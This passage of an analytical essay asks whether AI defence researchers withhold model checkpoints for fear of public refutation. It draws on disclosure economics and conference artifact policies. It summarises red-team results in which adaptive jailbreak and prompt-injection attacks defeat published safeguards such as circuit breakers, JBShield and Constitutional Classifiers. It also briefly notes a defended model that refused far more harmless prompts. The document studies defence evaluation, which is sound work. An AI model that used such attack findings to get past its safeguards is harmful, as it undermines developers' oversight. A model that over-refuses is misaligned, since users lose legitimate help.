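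Cheap agents also make a released checkpoint more useful because they can do much of the work of testing it. If a developer published an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model, a volunteer's agent could run a long relearning test on it and on a control over a weekend, using about $200 of computing at the assumed price.

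## Do authors lose more by being publicly broken than by being untestable?

Agents that can test a released checkpoint over a weekend can also refute the claim behind it in that time. Anyone with the weights of a defended model can attack it and publish the result. If the developers keep the model on their own machines, nobody else can attack it, and their claim goes untested. Researchers who expect someone to break their defence may therefore prefer not to release the model.

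Whether that preference makes sense depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Let q₁ be the chance that someone publicly breaks the defence if its authors release it, q₀ the chance if they don't, and C what a public break costs them. Let B be what they gain from release, such as citations and use by others, and U what they lose when readers can't check their claim. Withholding pays if

(q₁ − q₀) × C > B + U.

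For academics, U is probably close to zero, because conferences routinely accept papers without weights. Researchers know a fair amount about how defences fare once attackers target them, which bears on q₁. The evidence on C is much thinner and comes mostly from other sciences.

### What happened to the defences that people attacked

The longest record concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them, though a person would hardly notice the change. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting such images in early work. Athalye and colleagues later studied nine defences from ICLR 2018 and circumvented the seven that only hid the information standard attacks rely on.

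Defence authors responded by testing their work harder. Almost none tried an adaptive attack on their own defence in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The inventors of one, k-Winners Take All, had claimed that their model classified 13.1% of attacked images correctly, or 50.0% with training on adversarial examples. The new attack cut those figures to 0% and 0.16%. Training on adversarial examples normally gives real protection, so adding this defence had made the model less robust. Another defence, which its inventors claimed could detect 71.4% of altered images, detected none under the new attack.

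Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without new techniques. They found that many authors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. They also say the ideas behind these defences may still have merit if someone backs them with a strong evaluation.

Language models brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email, to make the model act against the user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also ran a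 competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. The defence that held up best, a separate detector called PIGuard, still let 71% of attacks through.

They blame the way researchers test these defences. They think adaptive testing of language model defences is worse than the testing of image defences was a decade ago. Many authors use a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose attack with a small computing budget and don't adapt it to the defence.

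In 2024, the company Gray Swan published the code for circuit breakers, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, along with two defended models. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the strongest kind of attack in the original evaluation and succeeded every time against both models. That kind of attack requires the weights, so it doesn't show what someone could do through a chat window, but Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate with written prompts.

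In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) re-examined a detector that flags a prompt only if the model's activations show signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its inventors had reported a 0% success rate for their own adaptive attack in some settings. Derya and Sunar designed a stronger attack, which kept working when they recalibrated the detector with different amounts of data.

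| Defence | Attack success in earlier tests | Attack success in the re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, two released models | 15.7% and 9.6% | 100% on both | Schwinn and Geisler |
| Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in a prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
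| MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| JBShield, detector only | 0% | 46.2% on average, 53.4% at most | Derya and Sunar |
| JBShield, full system | 0% | Up to 30.7% | Derya and Sunar |

The rows are not comparable, because the tests used different models and definitions of success. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all, not how much effort that would take. The JBShield result is the mildest. Even the strongest attack on the full system failed more often than it succeeded, so JBShield would still give its users some protection.

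A few defences have held up better. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand attacks the developer generates during training, still gives image classifiers real protection, though it scales poorly and somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) re-tested seven safeguards around an open language model. A separate classifier that judges prompts and replies cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%, although a different attack with a much smaller budget succeeded 19% of the time. Another safeguard cut the first attack's success rate to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their test was harder than the inventors' own, and they do not present their results as corrections.

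On this record, the authors of a new defence should expect it to fail if a skilled attacker takes it on.

### Attackers pick targets they can run

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post published within days of Gray Swan's release, easily broke the model with an attack guided by the model's internal activations. It found the model moderately vulnerable to a variation on the attacks in the original paper. It also found that the model's refusal rate on one large set of harmless prompts had risen from 4% to 38.5%. Outsiders could find all this so soon because they had the models.

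Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, show most clearly how defences escape testing. They wanted to know whether AI agents could break published image defences, so they tried to gather as many defences as possible. They started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years, and used software to narrow these to 1,652 that might propose a defence. They then dropped every paper without a link to code and picked 211 that were definitely defences and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours' work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 46 papers.

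This benchmark left out 165 of the 211 defences, or 78%, even though their authors had published code. The number left out because they had no code is unknown, since the 1,652 papers included many on other subjects. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not calling the other papers wrong. But any attack based on their collection can hurt only authors whose code still runs.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted and that each illustrated a distinct idea. Availability was not a criterion, and they reported every defence they had initially selected. Still, the code for all thirteen was public or available on request. If 80% of eligible authors had been willing to share, the chance that a random thirteen would all have done so is about 5% (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). At 90%, the chance is about 25%. Either nearly all defence authors of that period were willing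 to share, or ease of access influenced the choice without being a rule.

An attacker who can't get the model can train a copy, develop an attack on it and, if they can send inputs to the original, try the attack there. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because two separately trained networks of the same design can differ a lot. These attacks therefore can't usually disprove a claim that a model gets 50% or fewer of the attacked images right. If the attacker tests only the copy, as Zloczower and colleagues did, the inventors can still dispute the results.

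Keeping weights private protects a claim much less if outsiders can still query the system. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences and used an attack that required the weights against only one. Their automated attack got past another, Google's proprietary Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. Claims about an unlearned model kept only on a laboratory's own machines are much harder for outsiders to refute than claims about a commercial chatbot.

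Release is also getting riskier for authors with weak defences. In early 2025, the best agent in the benchmark succeeded on only 21% of the real defences, though another agent succeeded on 75% of simplified versions written as exercises. Agents have improved a lot since then, and can probably now attack many defences that no human expert would have bothered to attack.

### Why an attack is easier to prove than a defence

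The limit that Casper and colleagues describe for queries, where one can expose a failure but no number can rule failures out, also favours attackers over defenders. An attacker needs a single success, whereas a defence is only as good as its accuracy under the strongest possible attack:

robust accuracy = min over all permitted attacks a of accuracy(model, a).

Each new test can lower a defence's measured robustness but never raise it. A defence with a 90% chance of surviving each of twenty independent attacks would be unusually strong, but it would have only about a 12% chance of surviving all twenty (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

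This asymmetry should make attack papers easier to write, but academic publishing offsets part of the advantage. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to describe a new kind of failure that breaks eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences. Derya and Sunar attacked only one defence, but they also proposed a replacement. They report that their best attack on it, designed with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded 7% of the time and took thirteen times as much computing. They promise to release code only after peer review, so for now outsiders would have to rebuild the replacement to test its claimed robustness.

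Attackers' need for novelty lowers q₁ for most authors. An expert would gain very little from breaking one more unlearned 7-billion-parameter model, so probably won't try. The authors most likely to face a public attack are those whose defence has drawn attention or illustrates a general idea, as circuit breakers did.

Defenders also respond to publication incentives. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on improving target metrics and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation. According to the paper, this produced ad hoc defences that looked effective until later evaluations showed that most were flawed. Under these incentives, authors benefit from reporting a good number at publication and have little reason to help anyone lower it.

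*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits public attacks and a high standard for publication with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that gained attention. Carlini's group became known for brief rebuttals of new defences, and Tramèr and colleagues published guidelines in 2020 that gave authors a standard to meet before publication. The account gives no count of weak defences, and they could also have become rarer because some researchers stopped publishing in the area.

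Prominent attackers generally ask authors to be more open. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend time breaking their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to make it as easy as possible for others to attack, for instance by publishing the code and a simple way to query the system. Following this advice is likely to ruin the academics' own headline numbers.

Researchers whose defences were broken seem to have taken it fairly well. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before submitting their paper and offered to share code or examples. Every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked, and only one didn't reply. Schwinn and Geisler thank the inventors of circuit breakers for code, weights and help that reduced the work of attacking the defence. These are the attackers' accounts, though, and agreeing that an attack works doesn't mean that it was painless.

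### What a public break costs a researcher

The attack papers don't track what happens to the defences afterwards, so the best evidence on citations comes from other fields. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used several large projects that repeated experiments from psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that held up, and publishing the failure did not change this. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

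*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in machine learning. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. The same paper also describes a published critique that has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples it criticizes.

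O'Brien and colleagues still used circuit breaking as one of the defences in *Deep Ignorance*, published well after the attacks of 2024 broke it. That is reasonable for researchers who want to compare methods, and it means the inventors keep collecting citations. But citation counts probably understate the damage to a method's reputation, because every attack paper also has to cite the defence it breaks.

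Formal retraction hurts authors. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of authors who had retracted an article with closely matched papers by others. Citations to the earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year, except when the authors had reported the error themselves. Having a defence broken by a new attack is much milder than a retraction, since the authors usually reported their own tests honestly. And as Schaeffer and colleagues explain, the big machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction, so retractions hardly ever happen there.

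Researchers who challenge published work can lose out too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned baseline. He said publicly that the research community wouldn't value a paper about it, and never documented the finding outside Twitter. They add, from their own experience, that junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous laboratory's results may face unfair criticism and begin to doubt themselves. They acknowledge that many of their examples are anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens after a critique.

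C therefore looks small for most academics, though researchers can fear a loss that nobody has measured. A doctoral student with one paper may reasonably mind a public refutation more than a professor with a hundred. Because B and U are small too, even a mild dislike of being refuted could be enough to make a researcher keep a checkpoint private.

### Companies that invite attack

Withholding weights does not keep customers and journalists from hearing about a model's failures, because outsiders can find them by querying the hosted model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 without releasing its weights. Within days, SecurityWeek reported that two security firms, NeuralTrust and SPLX, had got around the model's safeguards, and that SPLX considered it nearly unusable for businesses without further protection. Both firms sell AI security services, which gives them a reason to publicise such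 findings. There is no good evidence that OpenAI lost any business because of the story.

Anthropic instead invited people to attack a new safeguard on terms it set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguard, which filters what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. Anthropic trained the filters on text generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a first private test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the system to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the company built one that was less restrictive and needed less compute.

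In February 2025 Anthropic opened the improved system to the public for a week, with eight questions of increasing difficulty. According to the company, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

Outsiders had broken Anthropic's safeguard in public, and the company announced the result itself. Because it had chosen the dates, the questions and the rules, it could present the breaks as the purpose of the exercise. It also kept the weights private, since participants saw only the system's replies. The company learned which attacks work, and readers learned that the safeguard was strong but beatable, which is more than a privately measured success rate would have shown them.

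A university group could copy this on a smaller scale by hosting an unlearned model for a few weeks and offering a modest prize. That would give good evidence about whether the model answers hazardous questions, but much less about whether the knowledge has been removed.

### Does this fear keep any weights private?

Attacks on released defences are well documented, and so is the low standing of work that refutes a single paper. Nobody has documented an author withholding a checkpoint for fear of being refuted. None of the six groups of 2026 researchers discussed earlier gives this reason, but an author with this motive would be unlikely to admit it, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

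Some evidence counts against the idea that authors withhold weights to avoid being publicly broken. Defence authors knew by 2020 that attackers had beaten most earlier defences, yet all thirteen teams that Tramèr and colleagues picked had shared their code or did so on request. An author who shares code may still withhold weights, but the inventors of circuit breakers published their models and then helped the people who broke them. Habit alone could also explain why some authors don't release weights.

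Two patterns would suggest that authors withhold weights because they fear being publicly broken. Papers that claim robustness might release weights less often than similar papers that make no such claim, though nobody has yet counted. Authors might also share code readily but refuse the checkpoint when someone asks for it in order to attack it. A researcher could test for the second pattern by asking a few dozen authors for their checkpoints, mentioning an adaptive attack in half of the letters and a routine comparison in the other half, and recording the answers.

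### Changing what researchers get credit for

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences create a track for "refutations and critiques", a name they chose over "reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still come with a misleading story. Expert reviewers would assess each critique, and the criticised paper's authors could take part in the review, which would give them a fairer hearing than they get on social media. Researchers could also submit critiques of their own work. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it impractical to prevent flawed papers through better peer review, since reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. They suggest starting with a pilot and include a sample critique of an ICLR 2025 paper.

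Such a track would make it worthwhile to break a single defence, which currently earns little credit. On its own, it would also make withholding a checkpoint slightly more attractive to authors, because it raises q₁ but not q₀. The proposal targets published claims that are misleading or wrong, and a critic would find it hard to show that a claim is wrong without the model. Reviewers could offset this by also accepting critiques whose main finding is that nobody outside the original group can test the claim.

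Letting researchers publish confirmations would also help, because developers with a sound defence would then have something to gain from an outside test. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for its 2026 meeting in Sydney welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failed replications of papers published since 2025. The conference has adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, previously a separate event, as an experimental track. Researchers must first get their study accepted by a journal, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), and the paper appears in that journal's proceedings, not in those of NeurIPS. NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but does not ask for checkpoints.

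If the finding on self-reported errors carries over from retractions, authors who release their checkpoint, attack it themselves and publish the results may lose nothing when the defence turns out to be weaker than they first claimed. Both the proposed refutations track and the reproducibility track could give them credit for this work.

Reporting that an attack failed would not be enough to confirm a defence, because a low-effort attack can fail even against a weak one. Tramèr and colleagues complain that attack papers usually show only the attack that finally worked, not how the attackers found it or what else they tried. Someone who tries to break a released model and fails should publish the attempts, the computing budget and the settings, so that the next attacker can start from there.

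## What does a refusal to release tell an outsider?

Most developers who withhold a checkpoint give no reason, so outsiders have to interpret the refusal itself. The defence may be weak, the developer may be worried about hazard, trade secrets or cost, or withholding may be a habit. Around 1980, economists asked a similar question about sellers who say nothing about the quality of their products. Their work was not about model weights, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

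### Why buyers should read silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. He can stay silent or be vague, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee. If he guarantees "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by guaranteeing "at least seven". If he guarantees nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even when it is low. Economists call this result unravelling, because silence stops being worthwhile for the best sellers, then the next best, and so on down to the worst.

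Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't falsify it. He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown. A reader of a paper about a defence is in a similar position, because the defence's inventors chose which attacks to report. By Milgrom's logic, the reader would assume that any omitted attack did at least as well as the most successful one reported.

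*Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) lists four conditions for unravelling. The audience must know that the seller has the information, disclosure must be free, the audience must be able to believe what the seller discloses, and both sides must correctly anticipate each other's decisions. Publishing a checkpoint meets the third condition unusually well, because outsiders can test the model themselves. The other three are more doubtful for AI developers.

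### When some developers really cannot release

Later economists explained why silence can persist. According to the summary in Richardson (2001), *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, the higher that cost, the better the news has to be before anyone discloses it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager had anything to disclose. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to having nothing to disclose is being truly unable to release the weights, for example because its base model is private and dangerous.

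Suppose that every defence has a quality between 0 and 1, that all values are equally likely, and that each developer knows the quality of its own defence. A share p of developers cannot release their weights, however good their defence is. Outsiders test every released model and learn the quality of its defence. They can't tell why the other developers are silent, so they assign each of them the average quality of all the silent ones, t. A developer that can release its weights will do so only if the quality of its defence is above t.

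The silent group then has two parts. The developers who can't release make up a share p of the total and have an average quality of ½. Those who could release but have a quality below t make up a share (1 − p)t, with an average of t/2. The average over both parts must equal t:

t = [p × ½ + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

This simplifies to (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, and the positive solution is

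t = √p / (1 + √p).

If a quarter of developers can't release, t is 1/3. The developers who could release but have a quality below 1/3 are a third of the remaining three quarters, or another quarter of the total. Half of all developers therefore refuse, and half of those that refuse could have released. For an outsider, a refusal raises the chance that a defence is among the worst third from one in three to two in three, which is evidence against the defence but far from proof.

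The result depends heavily on how many developers have a genuine excuse:

| Truly unable to release | Share of developers who refuse | Share of refusals from developers who could have released | Value outsiders place on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | Not applicable | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 64% | 80% | 20% | 0.44 |

A refusal to release counts more against a developer when fewer developers have an excuse. In the last row, outsiders value a silent developer only slightly below the overall average of 0.5. Machine learning research is probably closest to that row, since more than four papers in five come without weights. Researchers who withhold weights only out of habit count as "unable" here, because their decision doesn't depend on the quality of their work. A missing checkpoint from a typical academic group is therefore only weak evidence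 that its defence is poor.

Now suppose every developer can release, but releasing lowers a developer's payoff by c, measured in the same units as quality. The developer at the threshold gets t − c from releasing and t/2 from staying silent, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the worst fifth stay silent, and if c is 0.5 or more, nobody releases. Combining this loss with excuses raises the threshold further. If a quarter of developers are unable to release and c is 0.1 for the rest, the threshold is about 0.44, and about 57% of refusals come from developers who could have released.

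### What streetcar companies did

Most companies must now publish their earnings by law, so researchers have few chances to see whether companies would end up disclosing them voluntarily. Bourveau and colleagues found one in the American streetcar industry of the 1890s. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the main source of financial news at the time, began a quarterly supplement that aimed to cover every streetcar company in the country. No law required the companies to report their earnings, and the newspaper's subscribers paid for the supplement.

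About 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and almost all had by the eighth, in November 1896. Bourveau and colleagues judged the quality of the companies that had stayed silent by the earnings they eventually reported, relative to the capital invested in them. The average quality of the companies still silent fell steadily because the better ones kept disclosing. Grossman's argument predicts this order, though the process took more than a year and a half.

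Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to streetcar companies that had not yet thought through how others would behave. In the example where developers have no excuse for silence and lose nothing by releasing, a developer who believes that others release at random would expect the average unreleased defence to be worth 1/2, and would release only a defence worth more than that. A developer who expects others to reason this way would lower the threshold to 1/4, and another round would lower it to 1/8. The researchers estimate that many streetcar companies did little of this reasoning at first and more of it over time. They acknowledge that other kinds of learning could produce similar predictions.

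Streetcar investors had advantages that readers of AI papers lack. One ratio, earnings to invested capital, explained 58% of the variation in how investors valued the companies' shares, and nobody has a comparable number for the quality of a defence. The companies also faced the same investors every quarter, whereas a research group may publish a particular defence only once, so it has little chance to learn from the response.

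Audiences may also be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. The players who withheld it had, on average, accurate beliefs about how receivers would act, so they were taking advantage of the receivers' lack of scepticism.

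If some readers are trusting, developers can hide weak defences even when every developer is able to release. Suppose half of readers assume that every silent developer has quality 1/2, while the rest work out the true average of the silent group. Developers then release only if their quality is above 1/3. The threshold is the same when a quarter of developers are unable to release, but here every silent developer is hiding a weak defence.

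### How well the theory fits AI developers

Grossman's seller can count his apples, but a developer may know only how its defence performed against its own attacks, which are often much weaker than the ones outsiders devise later. Some developers will therefore release a weak defence in good faith, as the inventors of circuit breakers seem to have done. Others may avoid testing too hard so that they can honestly say they know of no weakness. Both make the decision to release depend less on the defence's true quality than Grossman's example assumes.

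The example also assumes that someone tests every released model, which experts have little reason to do. If nobody tests them, outsiders can mistake a weak defence for one as strong as those released alongside it, so its developer gains little by withholding the weights. A refusal is therefore more informative when the defence is prominent enough that its developer should expect an attack.

Timing also weakens the pressure to release weights. Conference reviewers decide on a paper within months, but an attack may come a year later, so a doctoral student who needs a paper accepted soon has reason to care more about the reported score than about what outsiders eventually find. Reviewers also routinely accept papers without weights, whereas Grossman's buyers assume the worst when a seller withholds information. If the people whose opinion matters most to a developer take the reported score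 at face value, the developer isn't under the pressure to disclose that Grossman's sellers face.

Developers who refuse to release weights usually disclose something else about their work. Several of the 2026 unlearning papers came with code, which reveals a good deal about the method. Outsiders should therefore compare a refusal with refusals by developers who published similar evidence. A group that shares working code but withholds its checkpoint gives less cause for suspicion than one that shares neither.

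These differences make the example's exact figures unreliable as estimates for AI. Its main implication still holds, because it depends only on some developers knowing their defence is weak and outsiders being unable to tell them apart from developers with a good reason to withhold.

### Why the excuse needs checking

Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify both the data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." He noted that the salesman's ability to conceal information would matter if the buyer couldn't verify that statement, but he did not explore that case. For AI developers, the corresponding statement is "we are unable to release this model." If outsiders can't check it, any developer can make it without penalty.

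Suppose a trusted outsider could check which developers are unable to release, in the example where a quarter of them are. Outsiders would value the developers confirmed as unable at their true average, 1/2. Developers able to release could no longer pass as unable by staying silent, so all of them would release, except possibly the very worst.

| Developers | Share of total | True average quality | Average value when nobody checks excuses | Average value when someone does |
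|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to release | 25% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Able to release, quality below 1/3 | 25% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Able to release, quality above 1/3 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Without checks, developers who can't release lose 0.17 each in reputation, and those hiding weak defences gain the same amount. Developers with an honest reason therefore benefit from a check if it costs them less than that loss. If a cheap and confidential check were available, declining it would look suspicious, because developers with an honest reason would have an incentive to accept.

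The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly accepted one false excuse in ten, however good the defence was, the share of refusals that came from developers who could have released their weights would fall from 50% to about 12%.

What the checker confirms matters more. The example assumes that being unable to release the weights is unrelated to the quality of the defence. That may be true when the obstacle is a trade secret, but not when it is leftover hazardous knowledge, because the worse the unlearning worked, the more reason the developer has to withhold the weights. Confirming that hazardous knowledge remains would refute the unlearning claim, so a developer who wants to protect the claim needs an excuse that a checker can confirm from the base model alone.

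Outsiders can check for themselves whether hosting costs justify withholding weights. When the base model is public, they can also check claims that a release would reveal secrets or create hazards. A developer who unlearned a public model and refuses to share the result therefore has few excuses left, although habit or the work of preparing a release could still explain the refusal.

Grossman also considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify. A seller can still promise to pay the buyer if the product fails, provided that both can observe the failure. A buyer who is promised full compensation doesn't need to know the quality in advance, and should suspect a seller who offers less. A developer that can't publish its weights could make a roughly equivalent promise by offering a large prize to anyone who recovers the removed knowledge, but the prize would mean little if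 nobody could retrain the model to try to win it.

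## Can conferences and journals make authors release checkpoints?

Conferences and journals have power over researchers, who need publications to get jobs and grants. They could reject any paper that claims a model has lost dangerous knowledge but comes without the model. At least one leading security conference already rejects papers whose authors withhold artifacts without a good reason, but the main machine learning conferences, which publish much of the work on unlearning, do not.

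### What the rules require

The USENIX Security Symposium has the strictest rule of the conferences compared here. Since the 2025 conference, it has required authors to share their artifacts by default, according to USENIX's *Artifact Evaluation*. For 2026, USENIX counts models as artifacts, along with code, data and test suites. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) tells authors to share everything needed to evaluate the paper when they submit it, or to explain any omission in an appendix on open science.

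If reviewers find the explanation unconvincing, the authors must provide the artifact or USENIX rejects the paper. After conditional acceptance, a separate artifact committee checks that a permanent public archive contains everything the authors promised and covers the paper's main contributions. Authors can restrict access to sensitive items, which amounts to a gated release, but they must publish the rest. USENIX withdraws acceptance if they restrict items that aren't sensitive.

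ACM CCS, another large security conference, requires a similar appendix. IEEE S&P, a third, lets authors choose whether to submit artifacts for checking. NeurIPS mentions model weights among the things that can help others reproduce a result, and ICML encourages authors to submit code.

| Conference | What authors must provide | Models or weights listed? | Excuses listed | Who judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
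| USENIX Security 2026 | All artifacts needed to evaluate the paper | Yes | Licences, non-disclosure agreements, ethical concerns, attacks that could do harm before defences are in place | Reviewers, then the artifact committee | Rejection, even after conditional acceptance |
| ACM CCS 2026 | A list of artifacts and how reviewers can get them | Yes | Licences, responsible disclosure, safety or privacy of study subjects, premature release of adversarial methods | Programme committee | None stated in the paper template |
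| IEEE S&P 2026 | Nothing | Yes, for authors who take part | None needed | Artifact committee | No badge on the paper |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Some way to reproduce or verify the results | Yes, as one option | Proprietary code, among others | Reviewers | Usually none |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing | No | None needed | Reviewers, who need not open the supplement | Availability of code counts in the decision |

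ICLR also encourages authors to submit code and lets reviewers choose whether to read it, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. They found stricter rules at two conferences outside the main machine learning conferences. VLDB, a database conference, requires authors to submit code. ASIACCS, a security conference, does too, but it accepts valid reasons for not submitting and had no process for evaluating the code in 2026.

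Reviewers for the journal TMLR mainly ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. TMLR has no special rule for checkpoints, but a reviewer can ask authors to narrow a claim that goes beyond their evidence.

USENIX has already revised its rule. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, "encourages" authors to release models and other artifacts as far as confidentiality and "industry protections" allow. It still makes acceptance conditional on publishing every submitted artifact that can be public, but it no longer states that reviewers can overrule an excuse for withholding one. A later call for artifacts may restore that statement. The call also asks authors to show reviewers, in confidence, any artifacts they can't publish, so an unlearning group could keep its checkpoint private and still let reviewers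 examine it.

### One unlearning paper under each rule

Suppose a university group removes hazardous biology knowledge from an open model with 8 billion parameters and claims in a paper that retraining does not bring it back. The group shares its code but not the checkpoint, explaining that some of the hazardous knowledge might remain.

NeurIPS reviewers could accept this paper without considering the excuse. NeurIPS asks that a paper introducing a new algorithm make clear how to reproduce it, and that a paper introducing a new model provide either access to the model or a way to rebuild it. The group's code and the public base model satisfy both requirements. Answering "no" on the checklist probably wouldn't get the paper rejected either, since NeurIPS tells reviewers that this is generally not grounds for rejection, though it does reject papers that omit the checklist.

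The checklist question on safeguards covers only models that authors release, so the group could answer that it doesn't apply, as Choi and colleagues did. ICML and ICLR reviewers could also accept the paper, and at ICML the code would count in its favour. A TMLR reviewer might ask the group to write that the model resisted the attacks the group had tried, instead of claiming that retraining can't restore the knowledge.

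At IEEE S&P, the group wouldn't have to justify withholding its checkpoints and could still earn a badge for its code. IEEE S&P supports delayed release, for example of attack code under embargo, but won't evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public, so a company couldn't earn a badge for a model it keeps private.

ACM CCS would require the group to justify withholding the checkpoint. Avoiding the premature release of adversarial methods would be a weak justification, because an unlearned model is a defence and the version before unlearning is already public. The conference encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts. The group could offer a model that had unlearned invented birthdays, which would let outsiders test the method but not the biology claim.

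USENIX reviewers would have the best grounds for rejecting "ethical concerns" as an excuse, since releasing an unlearned copy of a public model adds almost no risk. But the call for artifacts doesn't tell reviewers to consider marginal risk, and some would probably accept the excuse without questioning it.

The group could also present its method as the contribution and list only the code, since authors choose which artifacts to list. The artifact committee would then have to decide whether a checkpoint was one of the paper's main results. USENIX's *Submission instructions* mention a box that authors can tick to declare that artifact evaluation does not apply to their paper. A false declaration would be risky because reviewers can see what the paper claims, but the process relies on them to notice.

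If the base model were a company's private one, USENIX reviewers would have good reason to let the company withhold the checkpoint. They would still expect it to share what it could, such as source code. The company could then publish the claim that unlearning had removed the knowledge from its model, and no outsider could retrain the model to check. USENIX's 2026 rules don't require authors to narrow a claim when they withhold the artifact needed to test it.

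### What happened when USENIX made sharing mandatory

The statistics page *USENIX Security* counts the artifacts the conference evaluated each year. An artifact is "functional" if evaluators could use it and "reproduced" if they obtained the paper's main results with it.

| Year | Artifacts | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced, as a share of artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 98 | 65 | 57% |
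| 2023 | 140 | 119 | 96 | 69% |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| 2025, sharing mandatory | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |
| 2026, first of two rounds | 149 | 51 | 44 | 30% |

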